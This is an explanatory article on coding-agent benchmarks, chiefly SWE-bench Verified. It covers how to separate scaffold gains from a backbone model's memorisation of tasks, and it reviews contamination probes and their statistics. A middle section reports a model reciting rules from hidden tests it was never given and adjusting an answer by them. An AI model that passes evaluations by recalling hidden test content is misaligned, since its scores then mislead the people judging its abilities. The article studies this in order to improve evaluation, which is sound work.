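# Separating scaffold gains from model memorisation in coding-agent benchmarks

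## What a coding-agent score measures

A coding agent consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a scaffold, the software that lets the model open files, run commands, edit code and read the results. Developers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an automatic check. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose tests pass after the agent's change. It measures the backbone and scaffold together. When a team swaps in a new scaffold and the rate rises, the team usually credits the scaffold, but the rise could also come from a change of model, answers memorised in training, answers the agent could find during the test, or chance.

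### From issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became the standard benchmark for coding agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A user files an issue, a written report of a bug or request for a feature. A contributor responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they accept it. In each SWE-bench task, the agent receives the project as it was before the merge and has to write changes that resolve the issue.

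OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one such task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. According to the issue, the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads the variable `kern` before it has a value. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, but not the tests or the gold patch, which is the human-written fix used as the benchmark's reference solution. In a typical run, the agent finds the function, reproduces the crash, edits the code so that it no longer reads `kern` too early, and submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove.

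The evaluation software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human-written gold patch is in place. For this task, the new test checks that `kernS` turns the text from the issue into the correct expression. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and they catch a patch that repairs `kernS` but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit.

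A patch can pass without resembling the gold patch. An agent gets the same score whether it works out the fault from the code, finds the fix on the web, or has a backbone model that memorised the fix.

### Twelve repositories, 2,294 tasks, then 500

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in twelve popular Python repositories. They kept those that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or that produced installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the gold patch changes 33 of them. The best model they tested in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks from the issue text and a few files selected by keyword search.

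Some of those tasks were close to impossible regardless of an agent's skill. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores one of its options. The hidden test passes only if the code raises a deprecation warning with exact wording that contributors settled in a discussion the agent cannot read. To remove such cases, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers, who screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers labelled each task separately, and the most severe label counted. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly for vague issues or for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI then built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, including as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

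The SWE-bench Verified tasks cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the tasks and that five repositories supply over 80%. Annotators thought that about 90% of the fixes would each take an experienced engineer an hour or less. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and all of the issues and their fixes were public by the time the original SWE-bench appeared in October 2023.

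In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce the gold patch or the exact task wording for some tasks. The flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the full set, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. Verified is still in use, and most published scaffold comparisons from 2024 and 2025 are based on it.

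### What a scaffold contains

A language model on its own produces only text. In the short definition of Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, the surrounding software determines what information reaches the model, which tools are available to it and how the work proceeds from one step to the next. Lewis and many others call this software the harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, draws the line in the same place: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." (Confusingly, some writers also use "harness" for the separate program that applies the patch and runs the tests.)

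Most scaffolds are built around a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns a request, for instance to search for a function name. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of thirteen open-source scaffolds and compared them along twelve dimensions in three layers:

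- Control: how the loop works and who drives it. Seven of the thirteen use the plain loop above as their main structure. Agentless instead runs a fixed sequence of steps, and Moatless Tools explores alternative edits as branches of a tree and scores them.
- Tools and environment: which actions the model can request, how it edits files, how it finds relevant code and where its commands run. The number of tools ranges from 0 in Aider, where the user picks the files, to 37 in Moatless Tools.
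- Resources: how the scaffold stores the conversation, shortens it when it outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), divides work among several models and keeps memories between sessions.

Eleven of the thirteen combine several kinds of loop, so a label such as "tree-search agent" says little about why one scaffold outscores another.

The scaffold mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, is at the small end. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, the standard command shell. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, it still scores above 74% on Verified with a strong model. Full products are far larger. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code also has a simple loop at its centre, but most of its code is in the surrounding systems, such as permissions,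 context management and delegation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can also use web search, recent commit history and notes from earlier sessions. OpenCode, an open-source product, is similar.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Bash only | 18 or more, plus plug-ins | File, search, shell and web tools, plus plug-ins |
| When the context window fills | The run crashes | Cuts old tool outputs, then has a model write a summary | Several stages of trimming, then a summary |
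| Delegation | None | Sub-agents with different permissions | Subagents with their own context windows |
| Memory between sessions | None | Full session history in a database | Notes by the model and instructions by the user |
| Source | Rombaut; PyPI | Rombaut | Liu and colleagues; Anthropic |

Scaffolds have made a large difference to scores in the past. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. The gaps look smaller among recent agents. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 447 tasks, and eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds running the same model were within 5 percentage points.

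### Scaffold gain

The quantity that a scaffold developer wants to know is the difference in resolve rate between two scaffolds with the same backbone on the same tasks. This is the scaffold gain, G:

G = R(model, new scaffold, tasks) − R(model, old scaffold, tasks)

R is the resolve rate, and G is measured in percentage points of resolve rate, or "points" for short. Tasks that both scaffolds resolve, or that neither resolves, contribute nothing to G. Newly resolved tasks and newly missed ones offset each other, so G can be small even when many tasks change outcome. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, if the new scaffold resolves 40 that the old one missed and misses 25 that the old one resolved, G is 15/500, or 3 points.

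*Harness or Model?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks in two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex kit and a neutral alternative. The model resolved 55.6% of the tasks with Codex and 54.4% with the alternative. If Codex is treated as the new scaffold, G is 1.25 points before rounding.

The subtraction isolates the scaffold's effect only if everything else is equal on both sides. The main model has to be the same version with the same settings, including any setting for how long it reasons. Two scaffolds with the same main model may still differ in the other models they call. Rombaut found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, calls four different models, while mini-SWE-agent calls one.

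To compare two scores, the tasks have to match one for one. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, which is enough to shift a rate slightly from one measured on the full set. It also upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026, so if one model was scored before that date and another after it, their scores reflect different scaffolds as well as different models. The environment has to match too: the repository state, installed packages, tests and network access.

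Budgets are harder to equalise, because a scaffold may be designed to use a larger one. In its original configuration, Agentless generates about 40 candidate patches per task and picks one by majority vote. Rombaut points out that such an agent may outscore one that writes better individual patches. The extra attempts are part of the design, so the gain is real, but a fair report also gives the single-attempt rate.

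Measuring a scaffold gain requires comparing scaffolds on the same model, and leaderboards seldom provide that comparison. SWE-bench describes its full Verified leaderboard as comparing arbitrary systems, in which the model and scaffold change together. The default view on the SWE-bench site now shows every model running in mini-SWE-agent. This is a sound way to compare models, but it doesn't show scaffold gains because the scaffold is fixed.

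### Five explanations of a higher score

Suppose a team reports a score of 72% with its new scaffold, up from 68% with an older one. The new scaffold may have caused the gain, since better search tools or context-window management may let the backbone model resolve tasks it could not resolve before. An ablation, which removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged, can show which component raised the score.

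The model may have changed. The older score may come from an earlier version of the model or a lower reasoning setting, or the new scaffold may send part of the work to a second, stronger model.

Training exposure is harder to see from outside. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks, their solutions or their source repositories in a model's training data. Memorisation is the model's ability to recall task-specific content from training that its prompt does not supply. Contamination does not guarantee memorisation, since a model may have trained on a fix and retained nothing usable from it. An exposed task is one whose solution the backbone probably saw in training, and a clean task is one whose solution it could not have seen. The two main kinds of clean task are post-cutoff tasks, which date from after the end of the backbone's training data, and held-out tasks, which are kept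 private from both model and scaffold developers. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues proposed using post-cutoff tasks. When two scaffolds run on the same backbone, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of memorisation only if both scaffolds bring out the remembered content equally well.

Run-time leakage occurs when the agent can find the answer during the test, for example on the web, in the repository's history or in the issue text. A scaffold with a web search tool can look up a public fix. An agent with only a shell can still read later commits if they remain in the repository, and download a page if the network is open, so giving the agent few tools does not prevent leakage. Some researchers count a fix suggested in the issue text as a leaked solution, but Brand and Denain regard it as a normal feature of good bug reports.

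The remaining explanation is chance. A model's output varies from run to run, and so does the set of tasks it resolves. When the backbone, scaffold and tasks are all the same, any difference between two runs is noise. The 1.25-point difference for GPT-5.5 could easily be noise too. *Harness or Model?* reports a 95% interval of −4.4 to +6.9 points, which is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a useful gain.

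## How memorisation distorts an apparent scaffold gain

Subtracting one scaffold's score from another's on the same model cancels the effect of memorisation only if memorisation raises both scores equally, which is a fairly narrow condition. The usual defence of these comparisons is that it does, because both scaffolds use the same weights and so the same memorised content. This makes them look safer than comparisons of two models on public tasks, where one developer may have trained on the benchmark and the other may not have.

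### The cancellation argument

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) offer a version of this defence in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* Their tool, TestPrune, selects about nine tests relevant to the reported issue from the thousands a project already has, so that an agent can run them while it works. They added it to existing agents and kept the backbone model fixed. Trae Agent's score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 65.0% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-agent's score with Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Lite.

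The TestPrune team accepts that the models have probably seen the repositories, but believes that this has little effect on its results. TestPrune asks a model to name ten relevant test files and sometimes to break a tie between tests. It never asks for code, so the team thinks it adds no contamination. The team also cites a remark by Jimenez and colleagues that a task's difficulty does not correlate with its date. However, that remark concerns the models of 2023, and later models could have trained on every task in the benchmark.

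The argument about TestPrune is reasonable for the tool itself, but the tool's output goes to an agent that does write code. In the experiment with Agentless, the agent had already generated 40 candidate patches per task, and TestPrune changed only the tests used to choose among them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the resolve rate on Verified rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, and to 55.6% when the team also added tests from a second tool. If some of the candidates were remembered fixes, a better selector would submit those fixes more often, and part of the rise would depend on memory. Chen and colleagues ran no tasks that postdate the models, so their results do not show how large that part is.

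The condition for cancellation is easy to write down. For a given scaffold and a set of exposed tasks, let *a* be the resolve rate that the agent would reach if the backbone had never seen the tasks, and let *m* be the number of points that memory adds. The measured rate is *a* + *m*, so the measured gain is:

G_exposed = (a_new − a_old) + (m_new − m_old)

The developer wants to know the real scaffold gain, but the measured gain also includes any difference in the number of points memorisation adds to each scaffold's score. That difference is zero only if memorisation adds the same number of points to both. For example, if it adds 15 points to each, a real rise from 40% to 46% appears as a rise from 55% to 61%, and the measured gain of 6 points is correct.

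Using the same backbone does not guarantee this, even if both scaffolds bring out remembered fixes equally often. Memory can only add a task that the agent would otherwise have missed, and a better scaffold misses fewer. Suppose that recall alone resolves a share *q* of the exposed tasks under either scaffold, regardless of whether the agent could have worked out the fix. The measured rate is then a + (1 − a)q, and the gain becomes:

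G_exposed = (1 − q) × (a_new − a_old)

With *q* at 0.8, a scaffold that would raise an unexposed model from 40% to 50% raises the measured rate only from 88% to 90%. Equal recall under both scaffolds therefore reduces a 10-point gain to 2 points. Memorisation can inflate a gain only if the new scaffold elicits more recall than the old one.

Some empirical evidence supports cancellation, but it comes from comparing models, not scaffolds. According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), contamination distorts a ranking only when it affects some models more than others, and the study found such uneven contamination in just 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations. However, its method under-detects contamination in reasoning models, which now drive many coding agents. Two scaffolds can also be ranked correctly even when the measured gain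 of one over the other is badly wrong.

### Splitting the observed gain

Let *e* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are exposed. Because the resolve rate is an average over tasks, the observed gain is a weighted average of the gains on exposed and clean tasks:

G_observed = e × G_exposed + (1 − e) × G_clean

The table applies this to two invented comparisons. Each uses 300 exposed and 200 clean tasks, so *e* is 0.6.

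| | Memory inflates the gain | Memory masks the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks resolved | 210 → 246 (70% → 82%) | 270 → 273 (90% → 91%) |
| Clean tasks resolved | 80 → 84 (40% → 42%) | 80 → 100 (40% → 50%) |
| All tasks resolved | 290 → 330 (58% → 66%) | 350 → 373 (70% → 74.6%) |
| Calculation | 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 |
| Observed gain | 8 points | 4.6 points |
| Clean gain | 2 points | 10 points |

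On code the model has never seen, the scaffold with the 8-point gain resolves 42% of tasks and the other resolves 50%. A team that compared only the observed gains would still pick the first scaffold.

If the exposed and clean tasks are equally hard, the recall formula gives a possible explanation for these figures. In the inflated comparison, the share of exposed tasks resolved by recall alone would have to rise from 50% under the old scaffold to about 69% under the new one. In the masked comparison, that share would stay almost constant, at 82 to 83%, leaving few exposed tasks on which a much better scaffold could improve the result.

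In practice, exposed and clean tasks are seldom equally hard. Exposed tasks tend to be older and may come from larger or better-documented projects, and a new search tool might help more in a codebase the size of Django's for reasons unrelated to memory. A difference between G_exposed and G_clean can therefore suggest memorisation, but it measures memorisation only if the two groups are otherwise comparable. The clean group also has to be large enough to give a reliable estimate, and the 2-point clean gain in the table amounts to four tasks.

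The fixes in SWE-bench Verified have been public for so long that *e* is probably close to 1 for a recent backbone. The observed gain is then nearly equal to the exposed gain, and a developer can't recover the clean gain by dividing up the 500 tasks, so they have to measure it on other tasks.

### How a scaffold can change the use of memory

The scaffold supplies much of the text the model reads, and the wording of a request can affect what the model recalls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), the model stated rules from the hidden tests that nobody had given it while it was solving the task normally. When the researchers had it list the instructions it had received, it stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%). One task asks for a four-part harmonisation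 in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges, yet the model listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

Such recall can affect the answer the model submits. In a normal run on a task about radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation but decided against it because of an instruction it had never received. Its result fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

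This is good evidence that prompting changes recall. A scaffold that tells the model to restate all requirements before it writes code might have a similar effect, but this is conjecture. The experiment counted the rules the model stated, but did not measure whether stating them helped one scaffold resolve more tasks than another.

Drawing many samples could also bring out more memorised content. Suppose a model reproduces a remembered fix in 5% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes one attempt will seldom benefit, but one that makes 40 independent attempts has an 87% chance of producing the fix at least once. The scaffold still has to pick that patch, which is hard by simple majority vote and easier by running good tests. Extra attempts also help on clean tasks, so sampling inflates the gain only if it helps more on exposed tasks.

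The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied small models, with up to 344 million parameters, on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The effect of contamination on their written answers varied with the length of the solution and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Scaffolds often set the temperature and the number of attempts, so they could plausibly change recall in the same way. It is unknown whether the result applies to patches from large coding models.

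Memory can also make a useful component redundant. If the backbone model has memorised which file the maintainers changed, a better search tool may save a few steps but will not change the outcome. On an unfamiliar project, the same tool could determine whether the agent finds the fault. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) is among the papers that warn that models remember parts of SWE-bench tasks. It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that this hides the benefit of search tools.

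Exposure to a fix does not always make a scaffold's help redundant. Chen and colleagues describe a Lite task involving Django's autoreloader, which restarts a program when its files change but failed to track `manage.py`. The fix had been public for years, but SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 patched the wrong function and spent 28 steps on test scripts that never reproduced the fault. With TestPrune, an existing test led the agent to the right function, and it resolved the task. The log looks like ordinary debugging, and the simplest reading is that the model did not remember the fix. But the test may have cued recall, and the log alone cannot rule that out.

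### Tests that reward knowledge of upstream names

Memorisation helps a model most when the issue and the repository do not contain enough information to pass the tests. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original GitHub project, whose maintainers wrote them to check their own fixes. Some of these tests require names or behaviour that do not appear in the issue.

Most of the flawed tasks in OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified are of this kind. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, which o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and a further team checked every problem they reported. The 59.4% of tasks that they found to be flawed break down as follows:

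- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They enforced details of the maintainers' implementation and so rejected other correct fixes.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked functionality that the task description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose tasks on which its model struggled, so these rates do not apply to the whole benchmark.

One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read Python type hints. The maintainers' fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent writes equivalent code under another name, the import fails and the tests never run. The name does not appear in the issue, but a model trained on later versions of pylint may have memorised it.

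OpenAI's clearest example of memorisation is a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the line "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which evidently came from Django's release notes or similar text. OpenAI uses this case to illustrate its first signs of contamination, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Information about Django's later development was enough to solve the task, even without memory of the gold patch or exposure to the benchmark.

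Such tasks can distort a scaffold comparison in both directions. A scaffold that helps the model debug more carefully may produce a correct fix and still get no credit, because the fix uses the wrong name. Another scaffold gets full credit without improving debugging if it happens to lead the model to use the upstream name.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how common tasks with overly strict tests are. They gave two language models the issue and the tests for each task, and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that fails the tests. They flagged a task only if both models answered yes. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%).

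The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. At those rates, a leading submission fails about 127 tasks, about 81 of them flagged. Most of the remaining room for improvement on Verified is therefore in tasks whose tests require something the issue does not state. When a new scaffold beats an already strong one by a few points, it is worth checking how many of the newly resolved tasks are flagged.

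Flagged tasks might be harder than others, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. Looser tests also accept more wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu made the same model loosen the tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches on flagged tasks were correct. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound.

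An agent may pass a flagged task by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the repository or recalling it from training. The study does not separate these, so a pass does not prove memorisation. It could reflect a real improvement in the scaffold, for example if the scaffold finds a naming convention by searching the code. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the missing details, given either the issue alone or the issue and the repository, and comparing models with different release dates. If a newer model can supply a detail without the repository and older models cannot, that would suggest recall.

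Newer benchmarks have had the same problem with their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended five months earlier, were broken. Overly strict tests and missing requirements were among the main causes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. These changes should make knowing upstream names less useful, but the upstream fixes are still public and older than the models under test, so a model may remember them.

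## Checking whether the model already knows the tasks

The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, but that does not show which of them a particular model remembers. Researchers test this by withholding information the model would need to work out an answer and seeing whether it answers correctly anyway. These probes range in difficulty from naming a file to writing out the fix. A correct answer can also come from a good guess or general knowledge of the project, so a probe needs a control set of comparable tasks that the model cannot have seen, which several published probes lack.

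Many of the detailed results concern models from 2024 and 2025 that developers have since replaced. These results are good evidence that models memorised parts of SWE-bench, but a team using a newer model has to run its own check.

### Naming the faulty file

Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked them for the path of the file that needed changing. The models saw no code and no list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for o3.

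On its own, 76% proves little. In 135 of the 500 tasks the issue text gives the path away, and someone who knows Django well could often name the right file without having seen the bug before. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same prompt on five other sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Range over ten models | Average | Average without path mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
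| SWE-bench tasks outside Verified | 200 | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer tasks, same repositories | 217 | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| RefactorBench (restructuring code) | 39 | 17–51% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 20–36% | 25.1% | 12.1% |

The last column leaves out tasks whose issue text contains a file path or an import statement. All the accuracy figures come from the paper's charts, which differ from its text in two places. The abstract gives a maximum of 53% for outside repositories, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3. The text gives 50 to 68% for the newer tasks, but the chart shows 43 to 59%.

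The second discrepancy affects Liang and colleagues' conclusion that the models have both instance memory and repository familiarity. Instance memory is recall of a particular task, such as which file its fix changed or what the fix was. Repository familiarity is knowledge of a project's layout, names and conventions, which helps with any task in that project, including new ones.

Instance memory should produce a gap between old and new tasks from the same repositories. The average gap is 17 points, or 19.5 points without the path mentions. OpenAI's screening of Verified for vague issues explains at most a small part of it. Clear issues make the file easier to name, but the models did almost as well on the SWE-bench tasks outside Verified. A better explanation, apart from instance memory, is that projects move and rename their files, and a model may know an older layout better than the current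 one. The gap could also understate instance memory, because most of the newer tasks postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily each model's training data, so the models may have seen some of them too.

If the models were especially familiar with the twelve SWE-bench repositories, they should do better on newer tasks from those repositories than on tasks from elsewhere. The chart shows no such gap (50.0% against 50.4%). The larger gap that Liang and colleagues cite, between Verified and the outside repositories, mixes the two kinds of knowledge. The models may still know Django and SymPy very well. The outside tasks come from equally famous projects, such as pandas, NumPy and PyTorch, so the comparison can't detect familiarity that extends to all popular projects. RefactorBench and the C# tasks are less well known, but they differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. For example, RefactorBench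 instructions average 15 tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or symbol), against 451 for a Verified issue.

The distinction matters to a scaffold developer because instance memory and familiarity need different remedies. New tasks from the same repositories remove instance memory but not familiarity. Familiarity helps someone who uses the agent on Django, but not a company whose code is private.

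### Naming every changed file

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a stricter version with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They counted how often the model named every file in the fix, as well as how often it named at least one. In half of the runs they also gave the model a list of the repository's files. For comparison they used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a bug dataset from which they drew five Python projects, and two monthly sets from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. By the training cutoff that they give for the two models, November 2024, both SWE-rebench sets are clean. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

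| | Verified (500) | BeetleBox (500) | SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only, all files | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| Issue only, at least one file | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Issue and file list, all files | 76.0% | 21.0% | 43.1% | 28.0% |
| Issue and file list, at least one file | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

The most striking difference is between 65% on Verified and 12% on the September set. The September set has only 50 issues, so 12% is six correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 24%. Even the top of that interval is far below 65%, so chance does not explain the gap.

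Prathifkumar and colleagues also state that results on Verified are always significantly better, but their own table contradicts this. When the models were given the file list and had to identify only one correct file, Claude 3.5 scored 87.2% on the January set and 83.6% on Verified. That difference is well within chance for 109 issues, and Claude 3.7 scored about 82% on both sets, so the results are best read as a tie.

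Part of the 65-to-12 gap probably comes from the number of files per fix, since naming every file is much harder when there are several. The study does not report that number, but a fix must change at least two files if the model named some but not all of the correct ones. The share of issues where this happened is therefore a minimum for the share of multi-file fixes. With the file list, it was 44% for the January issues, 46% for the September issues and 48% for the BeetleBox issues, but only 8% for Verified. The Verified figure may also be low because Claude 3.5 remembered the complete set of files for many fixes. Only the actual file counts could settle this.

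Counting an answer as correct if it names at least one correct file has the opposite bias, because a fix that changes several files gives the model more ways to be right. On that measure, without a file list, Claude 3.5 still scored 73% on Verified and 34 to 35% on the two newer sets. This gap is smaller than the one between 65% and 12%, but it is better evidence because the newer sets have more files per fix, which should raise their scores on this measure.

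The file list raised the rate of finding at least one file by 11 points on Verified and by 52 points on the January set, which suggests that the model already knew most of the paths in the Verified repositories. Either kind of knowledge could explain this. A coding agent can list the files, so already knowing the paths would help it less in a real run.

### Writing out the code

Models can often guess a short file path, but a long stretch of code is harder to produce by luck, so Liang and colleagues also tested eight of their models on the code itself. In each file, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the model to write them again from the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occur in the maintainers' version. Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified and 28.7% on other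 SWE-bench tasks, but only 18.2% on newer tasks from the same repositories. For GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, the difference between Verified and the newer tasks was about 2 points, so this evidence of memorisation mainly concerns the Claude models.

Most of a changed function usually existed before the fix, so a model could score well by remembering the old, faulty version. Liang and colleagues therefore checked whether each answer was closer to the faulty version or the repaired one. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version, though only by a few points. On the newer tasks, answers from six of the eight models were closer to the faulty version. Some memory of the fixes explains this reversal more easily than the issue text does, because the issue text describes the desired behaviour in both sets of tasks.

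In a second test, the model saw only the lines of code just before each changed passage, without the issue, and had to write what came next. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised Verified tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liang and colleagues treat these matches as memorisation. However, some changed passages are a single line that a good programmer might well write next, and a stronger model will guess such lines more often. The test was run only on Verified, so there is no rate on unseen tasks to show how much of the 31.6% is memorisation.

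Much newer models can reproduce far more than a function. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to build complete programs in an empty workspace without network access. Each of the 186 tasks starts from a written specification based on a public GitHub repository. They then measured the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original repository. This overlap exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. The highest value was 98.5%. Kimi K3 exceeded 50% on four tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on two, while the other eight models never did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the third-best resolve rate, peaked at 14.4%.

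Programmers working independently would be very unlikely to share more than half of their 12-token sequences across a whole program, so the high values are strong evidence of recall even without a control set. They also show how much models of similar ability can differ. But these are not SWE-bench tasks, and the original repositories had a median of 7,400 lines, so the figures are little evidence of whether models remember small fixes.

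### Questioning the model about the fix

OpenAI took a more aggressive approach in its February 2026 analysis of Verified. For each task, GPT-5 prompted three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained, from none to strong. A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

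One Django issue concerns usernames that end in a line break. The old code accepted them because its two username patterns ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task ID, `django__django-11099`, and a request for the exact task text and patch. Gemini's reply included the right file, a description of the fault, both corrected patterns and the line numbers of the changes. The line numbers can't be worked out from the ID, so Gemini had clearly memorised this specific task.

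OpenAI's example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix. The question also described the behaviour that the fix stopped. A model that had memorised only the old file could have given much the same answer, so the example does not distinguish instance memory from repository familiarity.

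OpenAI does not report how many tasks showed strong contamination, so readers can't calculate a rate from the results. It also doesn't describe a run on tasks the models could not have seen, which would show how often 15 turns of informed questioning produce a false alarm. The same method turned up fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch. The comparison is useful, but Pro is also public, so it isn't a clean control.

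### Comparing answers across separate sessions

Persistent questioning shows what a model can recall, and not necessarily what it does recall when it is simply asked to fix a bug. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, looked for recall in ordinary problem-solving. The idea is that a remembered answer should come out the same every time, while an answer that the model works out should vary a little, even with the sampling temperature set to zero. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine Verified tasks five times each, in sessions that shared nothing, and calculated a contamination score for each task:

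score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here *g* is the average similarity of the five patches to the gold patch, *d* is how much the patches differ from one another, and *s* is the spread in their similarity to the gold patch. Song counts a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

Two tasks scored above 0.95: the username task and a Django task on which OpenAI had shown GPT-5.2 recalling the fix. For each, the model's five patches were identical to one another and matched or nearly matched the gold patch. The model answered in about five seconds without explanation, compared with 17 to 21 seconds on the six tasks that scored below 0.6. In separate runs with the tests, it resolved these two tasks every time and never resolved the other seven.

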